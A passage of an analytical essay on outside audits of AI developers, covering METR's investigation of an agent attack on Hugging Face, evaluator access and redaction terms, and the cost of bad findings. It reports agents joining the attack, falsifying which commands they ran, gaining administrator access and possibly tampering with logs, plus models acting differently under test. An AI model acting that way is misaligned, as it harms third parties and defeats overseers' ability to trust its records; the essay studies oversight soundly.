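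GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. METR didn't catch Sol lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident it would have noticed. The investigators couldn't question the unreleased model because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They didn't get a larger set until the third visit, when a simple search for agents that had used the message board produced nearly 1,200 transcripts. To test whether this set was complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. It concluded that the set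 included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, though gaps within the transcripts reduced the activity it could see to a little over 90%.

Checking one set of records against another is better than taking the company's word for either, and other auditors could copy the method. It detects large omissions well but small ones poorly. If 1% of the messages had come from agents missing from the set, a random sample of 100 messages would have had a 37% chance of including none from those agents.

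In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also deliberately made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. METR thought it unlikely that agents had edited or deleted messages on the board, but couldn't rule that out either. By the time OpenAI copied the board on July 20, agents had gained administrator access to computers that ran it.

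The main finding, that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack, rests on so many records that quite a few errors wouldn't change it much. The claims about what the agents didn't do are weaker. For example, METR reported that the agents rarely seemed motivated to hide from humans, but it relied largely on searches by AI agents, and those searches might have missed the best-hidden cases. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including how training produced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work, could take weeks or months.

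### The two embedded programmes

Anthropic's arrangement with METR and OpenAI's arrangements with its four assessors offer more time than the Hugging Face investigators had, but they differ greatly in breadth. The table combines terms described by Reuters, thezvi, Mother Jones and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training, and Slack is the messaging service OpenAI's employees use.

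| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Company laptops and internal tools | Testing tools, computing power, monitoring systems | Its own platform for studying model internals | Samples and records from one training run | Testing tools and computing power |
| Unreleased models | Similar to risk assessment staff, without model architecture | Selected models and checkpoints | "Deep access", undefined | Checkpoints from that run | Selected models |
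| Internal messages | Not listed separately | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack |
| Staff conversations | Encouraged, as with colleagues | Approved staff, others only after telling OpenAI | Not specified | Not specified | Approved researchers |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion | Training runs and alignment | Misbehaviour in one training run | Quality and coverage of alignment tests |
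| Length | No end date announced | Four months | Not announced | Not announced | Six weeks |

The most important difference for auditing promises is scope. At Anthropic, METR can examine incidents and company practices, so it can trace suspicious behaviour by a model to the decision that allowed it. At OpenAI, METR may set its own priorities only within a single run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for desired behaviour. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its offer was narrower. The run is OpenAI's largest so far, so it is a sensible place to start and an unlikely choice if the company wanted to steer METR toward something harmless. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a wider assessment of its monitoring, but has not agreed on what it would cover.

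Anthropic also withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture from METR. Customers have an obvious claim to privacy, but without their data METR can see less of how people misuse the models. The exclusion for legal material may be more serious, because companies often bring in lawyers after an incident, and the frankest accounts of what went wrong may end up in privileged documents.

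OpenAI has given outsiders broader technical access before. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of METR and Redwood's three-week test of the company's monitoring. The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI later said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this. An evaluator with lasting access can check repairs by trying the attack again, but after a short visit there may be no outsider left to do this.

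### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's reply

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack. Employees usually need to talk freely with colleagues and read internal messages to do their jobs, so the access she described falls short of what Altman promised.

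OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to talk to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

OpenAI is right that the industry has no agreed standard for embedding. The AEF-1 standard covers access, but SecureBio's example of following it involves testing an unreleased model in a form as close as possible to the public version. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* cites the company's own playbook for outside evaluations, which covers what those evaluations should disclose, such as the system tested and the tools available to it. Evaluators did ask for access like a senior employee's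 in an open letter published in September, but developers haven't adopted the proposal.

Altman's promise didn't depend on an industry standard, though, because it included its own measure of how much access to give. OpenAI could have picked a team that does comparable work and given assessors what that team has. Anthropic did roughly this for METR a month earlier, and it had no more of an industry standard to follow than OpenAI did.

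Security is a better reason to limit auditors' access. AI companies worry that auditors could carry trade secrets to rivals, and an internal messaging system contains many secrets unrelated to safety. This concern could justify requiring auditors to use company laptops and pass background checks, and closing most channels to them. It is harder to see how it justifies closing the channels where safety staff discuss the tests that the auditors have come to examine.

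### Whether employees can speak to auditors

Employees often know about a problem long before an auditor finds any record of it. In its 2024 study of workplace fraud, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported that tips had uncovered 43% of the cases and external audits only 3%. Most of those cases involved employees cheating their employers, so the figures may not apply to companies that break public promises. But they suggest that an auditor that can't receive tips loses one of its best sources.

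Apollo's terms make it hard for OpenAI employees to report a breach to Apollo without the company knowing. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a few weeks before it announced these terms. It said they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that nobody had told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. He believed the real reason was that he had been warning for months that OpenAI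 was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and said he never had. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the three researchers' open letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

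OpenAI gave a very different account in a statement that Financial Express published in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had uncovered a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. The company denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety groups. It didn't specify which information they had mishandled, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

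The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI may have proof that it can't publish without revealing the same secrets again, and the researchers have an interest in how people see their dismissal. Either way, the remaining employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs, at least two of them after working with outsiders, but don't know what they did wrong. The researchers wrote that the dismissals were already making former colleagues afraid to speak, though nobody has measured this.

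OpenAI could reduce the damage without reopening the dispute by publishing a list of what staff may tell an auditor and promising not to punish anyone who stays within it. An auditor could also choose some interviewees by lottery. If it spoke privately to 40 employees chosen this way, an interview would no longer mark anyone as a troublemaker, and managers would find it hard to tell who had mentioned a problem. Neither measure fits the present system of approved lists. thezvi reports that all three former employees think the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden.

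### Checking conduct and checking models

An auditor can examine a developer's conduct or its model's properties. In an audit of conduct, the auditor might check whether the company ran a test before a release, whether a safeguard was switched on in March, or whether managers saw a warning. In an audit of properties, the auditor might check whether the model could help someone make a weapon or would deceive its users.

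Audits of conduct are generally more reliable because they concern past events that usually left records, and a second auditor with the same records should reach the same answer. The developer's promise also gives the auditor a standard to check against. For example, if a developer promised 20 working days of outside testing, the auditor can count the days.

A model's properties are harder to establish, because a test shows only how the model behaved in that test. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent trials, the usual statistical bound still allows a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. This assumes that the trials resemble real use, which they may not. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges that this could distort its own results.

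Conduct can be difficult to audit too. A decision that managers made in conversation may leave no record, and a developer can alter or withhold the records it does have. The Hugging Face investigation revealed a newer problem, that AI agents may tamper with the records of their own behaviour. If a company's agents have administrator access, an auditor can no longer assume that a log is accurate just because no employee had a motive to change it. Copies of important records should therefore go to a system that neither staff nor agents can edit.

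Some claims combine both kinds. One claim Apollo is testing at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This is about the models' past behaviour, so complete and accurate logs could largely settle it. Another is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. That is a prediction about cases nobody has seen yet, and four months of testing can make it more or less plausible but can't confirm it the way a log can confirm that a test took place.

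## What the public is allowed to read

Even when an auditor reports a breach, the public may be able to read only part of the report. Economic theory suggests that this should be rare, since a firm with good results has a strong incentive to publish them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument independently in 1981.

Suppose the quality of developers' safeguards ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and the public trusts each developer as much as it thinks the safeguards deserve. A developer can prove its quality by publishing its full audit, or it can publish nothing. If every developer stayed silent, the public would assume an average quality of 0.5, so those above 0.5 would gain by publishing. The developers still silent would then average 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. This repeats until every developer except the worst has a reason to publish. No one has to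 require disclosure, because the public takes silence as a sign of weaker safeguards.

### When silence has a good excuse

The argument fails if publishing an audit harms the developer regardless of the result, a possibility Robert Verrecchia added to the model in 1983. If a developer loses 0.1 on the same scale by publishing, perhaps because rivals learn from the audit, every developer below 0.2 stays silent. The silent developers average 0.1, so a developer at exactly 0.2 ends up with 0.1 whether or not it publishes.

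It also breaks down if the public can't tell why a developer is silent. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that managers with bad news can hide among managers who have no news. AI developers with bad results can similarly hide among those with real secrets. Suppose a quarter of developers, regardless of quality, can't publish for sound security reasons. The others then publish only if their quality is above one third. Half of all developers stay silent, and half of those could publish but are hiding poor safeguards.

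A developer's silence is more suspicious when few developers have a good reason for it. If only 4% had one, four in five of the silent developers would be hiding something. If a trustworthy auditor were allowed to say publicly whether a redaction is justified, developers without a good reason could no longer credibly claim to have one.

Readers may be less suspicious than the theory assumes. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people weren't nearly suspicious enough when a sender told them nothing, so senders gained by withholding bad news.

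In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi called Anthropic's August 2026 risk report a moderately positive sign overall, but only if the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Some alarming admissions in the report made that more plausible, but a company could also admit to several moderate problems and leave out a serious one.

### The fight over editorial control

Auditors have gained more rights to publish, though they started with few. In August 2025, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5, a condition it said applied to none of its other reports. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions, which included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". He said none of them affected the conclusions. The approval requirement seems to have done no harm in that case, but a company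 has little reason to use this power until an auditor writes something damaging.

In September 2026, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited by Reuters. One proposal for protecting trade secrets was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by October 8.

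Anthropic replied that Reuters' description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

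These replies don't necessarily contradict the sources. Anthropic was describing its current conversations, which may have changed since October 5. A company also doesn't need to approve a whole text if it can remove the confidential parts. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but the evidence in an AI audit may be confidential.

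### The terms that followed

On October 15, Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators. According to Reuters, evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. The third tier, which so far includes only METR, combines employee-level access with publication rights similar to those of the second tier.

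Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic may redact information such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Apollo's terms at OpenAI allow more redactions. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and will list the questions it couldn't assess. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security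 risks, intellectual property or "technical infeasibility", so that list may be long.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week in March, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs or if OpenAI formally attested to it. Otherwise, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to attest, and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

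The rule has some merit. An engineer may be mistaken, and a formal attestation puts the company on record, so lying in one is riskier for the company than an engineer's careless remark. But auditors need employees' accounts most when a decision left no written record, and in those cases OpenAI alone decides whether the public hears about it. Apollo's right to report a refusal helps, because readers can then know that something was left out. They still won't know whether OpenAI refused because the remark was false, secret or embarrassing.

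METR published its own approach on October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It has applied part of this by attaching a short statement on redactions to its reports. For its Frontier Risk Report on four developers, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted otherwise. The statement on its November report about Anthropic was very different.

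| Arrangement | Who decides on publication | What the company may remove | What the auditor may say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first tier | Anthropic | Anything, by refusing approval | Not reported |
| Anthropic's second and third tiers | The auditor | Some confidential material, in narrow categories for METR | Can dispute redactions publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo, except for unconfirmed staff remarks | Confidential information, including evidence | Can explain the effect on its conclusions |
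| METR's November report on Anthropic | METR, for its overall conclusions | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |

### METR's report on acceleration at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published this assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. This matters for safety because models that greatly speed up the development of their successors could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. The work lasted from August 12 to October 29, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of the report.

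Anthropic gave METR what METR called "unprecedented access to internal data". thezvi reproduces METR's summary of it, which includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts agents spent on them
- historical figures on the efficiency of training, data and computing use
- training compute in many areas, staff numbers, and which staff the company credited with progress
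- surveys of how much AI helped each team, and figures for lines of code and spending on AI agents
- about 15 interviews with key staff, on a broad set of agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones

Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considered the company's best informed on the subject, also met often with METR and helped with data and analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information because it was too sensitive.

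METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, but some disagreed.

The main published measurement behind it uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can't easily reproduce this result because some of the models aren't public. thezvi notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in Anthropic's documentation for a Haiku model, to 1.9. He thinks one could still argue from public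 models alone that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the current speedup, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These figures came from interviews and informal Slack polls, and METR warned that such self-reports were hard to interpret. If they were literally true, it would be odd for the company to be moving only twice as fast.

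METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR thought it might be overestimating the acceleration, because the index favours tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. It thought it might also be underestimating the acceleration, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

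### Whether Anthropic's own report had understated it

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that the speedup from AI was less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this estimate because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

METR reviewed the public and private versions of that report, along with other internal data. According to an Associated Press story carried by KSL, METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

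But the two estimates of "twice as fast" use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with the same research without AI, while METR's headline figure compares progress now with progress before October 2025, when staff were already using AI. Suppose AI had made research 1.3 times as fast by 2025 and has since made it another 1.5 times as fast. The total effect of AI would be a factor of 1.95, just below Anthropic's threshold of 2, and other causes could easily raise the overall acceleration since 2025 from 1.5 to 2. The two findings also came more than two months apart, and Anthropic finished training new internal models in between.

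The November figure alone doesn't prove that the August statement was false. METR's review is stronger evidence that the statement was misleading, because METR could compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately, which no outside reader could have done.

Outsiders could do a rougher check. In July, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR started from Anthropic's public claim that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In all of his models, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that a line of code was as valuable as it had been before 2025, which may not hold for code written by AI, and he noted that colleagues disagreed with him. The company's pace also depends on computing power, not just on researchers' output. But the figures he used are public, so anyone can dispute his assumptions.

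### Anthropic's redactions and its defence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks and a detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR could publish its overall conclusions and a table of the important evidence that showed what it could and couldn't discuss. METR said the public would have to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal.

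Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. He accepted that they made it harder for others to check METR's work. But he wrote that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He called this a tradeoff that Anthropic was still assessing.

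The argument about a roadmap is serious. If faster AI development is dangerous, an auditor shouldn't publish instructions for it. This justifies hiding a method, but it's a weaker reason for hiding a total, such as the share of the speedup that came from better algorithms. Rivals could still learn from a total where to look, though, and METR found some redactions hard to describe at all without giving away secrets. Commercial and safety concerns both favour the same redactions, so readers can't tell which concern led to them.

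McCandlish also pointed out that this project began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. This matters because the October terms for METR's embedded team allow a narrower set of redactions. An analysis of bottlenecks doesn't obviously count as customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. If Anthropic removes similar material from the embedded team's reports, METR will be able to say publicly that the redaction doesn't fit the agreed categories.

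### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The redactions also make it hard to judge whether Ajeya Cotra was right that Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood under the policy.

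METR's range of 1.3 to 3 doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold if the threshold is near a doubling. If the threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, the cause of the speedup matters too. METR's full analysis estimated how much of the speedup came from compute, data and algorithms, but publicly METR could say little more than that compute growth wasn't responsible. Anthropic therefore judges whether it has crossed its own threshold, and it has also hidden some of the evidence an outsider would need to challenge its verdict.

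### What a conclusion is worth without its evidence

Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning implies that readers should assume the redacted evidence is bad for Anthropic, but it isn't clear what "bad" means here. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November. Evidence of very fast progress might alarm people who worry about safety and delight investors, while evidence that progress was about to stall would reassure the former and disappoint investors. The redaction doesn't show which kind of evidence Anthropic withheld.

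thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the published evidence does. That may be right, since METR says the hidden part influenced its conclusions most. But METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Another competent team might have read the same material and arrived at 1.4.

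A reader who can't see the evidence has to decide how far to trust the auditor. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's pace has doubled, and that a reliable auditor would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 10% of the time if it hadn't. If the reader fully trusts the auditor, a report of a doubling raises the reader's estimate from 30% to 77%. If the reader thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the auditor would have reported a doubling regardless of the evidence, the same report raises it only to 48%. Publishing the evidence would help the sceptical reader most, so redactions reduce an auditor's influence most among people who distrust it.

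METR's researchers had thought substantial acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power, so it is hard to argue that they simply found what they were looking for.

METR could also report that Anthropic had redacted important evidence, which is much better than leaving readers unaware of the redactions. When a developer writes its own risk report, it can omit evidence without any visible redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, although it relied heavily on non-public evidence. METR didn't review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

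### A second reader, a judge or a regulator

One remedy is to let a second auditor read the unredacted report. The sceptical reader in the example might have the same doubts about this auditor as about the first. If the reader thinks the two auditors' reliability is unrelated, agreement between them raises the reader's estimate from 48% to 67%. If the reader suspects that both would be wrong for the same reason, such as shared funders or a shared outlook, the estimate rises only to 49%. An accounting firm or a group of academic statisticians might therefore add more credibility than another organisation from the same small community, even if they knew less about AI. They could at least check whether the calculations followed from the data.

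Auditors can also review the redactions. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. Such a review comes close to the verified excuse that would let the 1981 argument still hold. Its weakness is that an auditor that objects to a redaction has to criticise a company whose permission it will need again.

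In court, the decision is made by somebody with no such relationship. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) requires a party that wants to hide part of a filing to list every passage and explain which legitimate interest justifies the redaction, what injury would follow without it, and why a smaller redaction wouldn't be enough. Developers could do the same for audit reports, with a retired judge or a technical panel ruling on disputes. Anthropic's general explanation, that it was removing confidential information which could help other developers, wouldn't meet this standard. An explanation that did might show that Anthropic needed to hide a method but could publish a total.

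A regulator could receive a confidential copy of the full report. American securities law offers a model. Companies may redact some of the contracts they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer explains that the Commission's staff can ask for an unredacted copy and comment on the redactions in private. The request and the closing letter become public, so investors know that the staff reviewed the redactions. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks lawmakers should read METR's full report.

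A regulator's copy is most useful when someone needs to act on the evidence, since a government could demand stronger safeguards without revealing how Anthropic speeds up its research. It does less for public trust unless the regulator also comments publicly, for example by confirming that the redactions were justified and the evidence supported the conclusions. Regulators also have their own interests, and one that wanted its country's companies to stay ahead might be slow to publicise a problem.

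In June 2025, METR suggested several levels of disclosure, to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. PulseAugur's summary of the proposal mentions METR's concern that a duty to disclose risks could give developers a reason not to discover them. Confidential disclosure reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, because a developer may worry more about the regulator than about press coverage.

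Technology may eventually let people check evidence they can't read. *Position* (2025), a paper on protecting the secrets of both developers and evaluators, discusses cryptographic and hardware-based methods. One simple method is already available. When METR finishes a report, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full version, a short code that would no longer match if a single word changed. If Anthropic released the full version two years later, when most of its secrets would be out of date, anyone could confirm that it was the original and compare it with what METR had said about it.

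Delayed release would come too late to help people decide whether to trust Anthropic now. But it would let them check how well METR had described the evidence in its earlier reports and judge its later ones accordingly, and METR would know this while writing. Anthropic would have to agree to the release date before the audit began, when it didn't yet know what the report would contain.

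## What a bad finding costs a developer

A published finding deters a developer only if somebody acts on it. Customers, investors, insurers, staff, regulators and courts each control part of the trust premium (R in the repeated-audit condition), and they have different reasons for withdrawing their share.

Unfavourable audits of AI developers have been too few and too mild to show much about how a bad finding affects a developer. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. Six days after the review came out,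 Anthropic filed publicly for its share sale. It presumably expected the criticism to do little damage, or a veto to do more.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was much worse news for OpenAI than any audit had been, so the months after it are a better test of how much a bad finding hurts a developer.

### OpenAI's business after the attack

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
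| Annualised revenue | $25 billion (end of February) | About $50 billion (September) |
| Quarterly revenue | About $6.7 billion (second quarter) | $10 billion (third quarter) |
| Quarterly operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Valuation | $852 billion (March) | $1.25 trillion (November) |

The February figure comes from The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge*. Many investors had believed the September figure was $70 billion, but Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that they had mixed up two ways of calculating it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports the quarterly growth used to calculate the second-quarter figure.

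OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost many users either. It claimed more than a billion weekly users in August, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*. In November it told investors that about 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, slightly more than in the second quarter. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts this at 8.5% of weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion of them.

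Lost trust may still have reduced OpenAI's revenue. The company also released a much stronger model in September, cut its prices aggressively and sold more AI agents, which could have hidden the loss. If revenue would have grown by 60% without the attack instead of nearly 50%, the attack cost OpenAI about $670 million in what was still a record quarter.

Anthropic is an imperfect comparison because, as it disclosed at the end of July, its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. Its revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, after growing by more than 140% in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi blames the slowdown mainly on customers liking its models less than OpenAI's. If many customers had left OpenAI for the company with the stronger reputation for safety, OpenAI's growth would probably not have sped up while Anthropic's slowed. This is evidence against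 a very large penalty from customers, but these figures could easily hide a moderate one.

Anthropic's customers could quickly punish it for a bad finding. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025 and that many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts. Amodei has argued that safety helps sell models, because businesses want ones they can easily control and understand (interview summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). The company's prospectus is more cautious. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that new models drove its revenue, though it also believed that "the market will reward"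 reliable and secure systems.

A customer can even punish a developer for keeping a restriction. Anthropic clashed with the US Department of War over limits on military uses of its models, and thezvi counts this among the choices that hurt the company substantially. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department in early 2026.

### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Studies of other industries suggest that companies lose much more reputation when they hurt the people they do business with than when they hurt strangers.

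Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that American regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. They subtracted the effects of legal penalties and corrected accounts from the fall in each company's share value, and attributed the rest to lost reputation. They estimated that this loss was about 7.5 times the legal penalties. But Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found almost no reputational loss among companies that had broken environmental laws, because the fall in share value was about as large as the legal penalties.

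Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) found the same contrast within one industry, among financial firms that British regulators had punished. On average the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, but it came from misconduct that hurt customers or investors, not third parties.

Bad audit findings and recalls fit this pattern fairly well. Menon and Williams (2010) found that share prices fell when auditors warned that a company might not survive. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) reported that shareholders lost far more from drug and car recalls than the direct cost of the recalls, and that rivals lost value too. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) rechecked the car recalls and found little sign of either effect, so the evidence on recalls is less secure than the evidence on accounting fraud.

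Many of the most important promises AI developers make protect people who aren't their customers. For example, OpenAI's customers could keep using ChatGPT while OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face. A broken promise about customers' own data would affect those customers directly.

Jovanovic estimates that reputation makes up 8.3% of the value of firms that recall products. At that share, OpenAI's reputation would be worth about $104 billion, but a broken promise that endangered only strangers might put very little of that at risk.

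### Investors and insurers

OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue, so it needs investors to keep funding its growth. Investors could therefore hurt it faster than customers could. By November, however, they had already put in the first $11 billion of a funding round that valued the company 47% higher than in March.

Both developers lowered their valuation targets that autumn. Bloomberg had reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic had discussed $2 trillion with investors before settling on $1.4 trillion. But investors had also learned that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion a year lower than many had believed, and Anthropic's growth had slowed, so either change could have happened without any concern about safety.

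Altman said in September that it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety, and OpenAI put off its listing until 2027. If safety was the real reason, the decision had a financial cost, because insiders have to wait longer for their money. But OpenAI might have waited anyway, given its heavy losses and a sceptical market.

Investors may also dislike restraint. AI shares fell sharply after Amodei called for a slower pace and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to Dagens PS. thezvi thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If investors paid extra for caution, the prospectus would probably emphasize both, although lawyers write prospectuses to avoid lawsuits as well as to sell shares.

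Anthropic is also hard for investors to punish, because in mid-2026 it still held about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Once its shares trade publicly, economists can measure how the price reacts to an audit report, and investors can sue over misleading statements. The State of AI points out that a company is legally liable for the risk warnings in its prospectus, whereas talking about existential risk had for years done Anthropic little harm and helped its brand.

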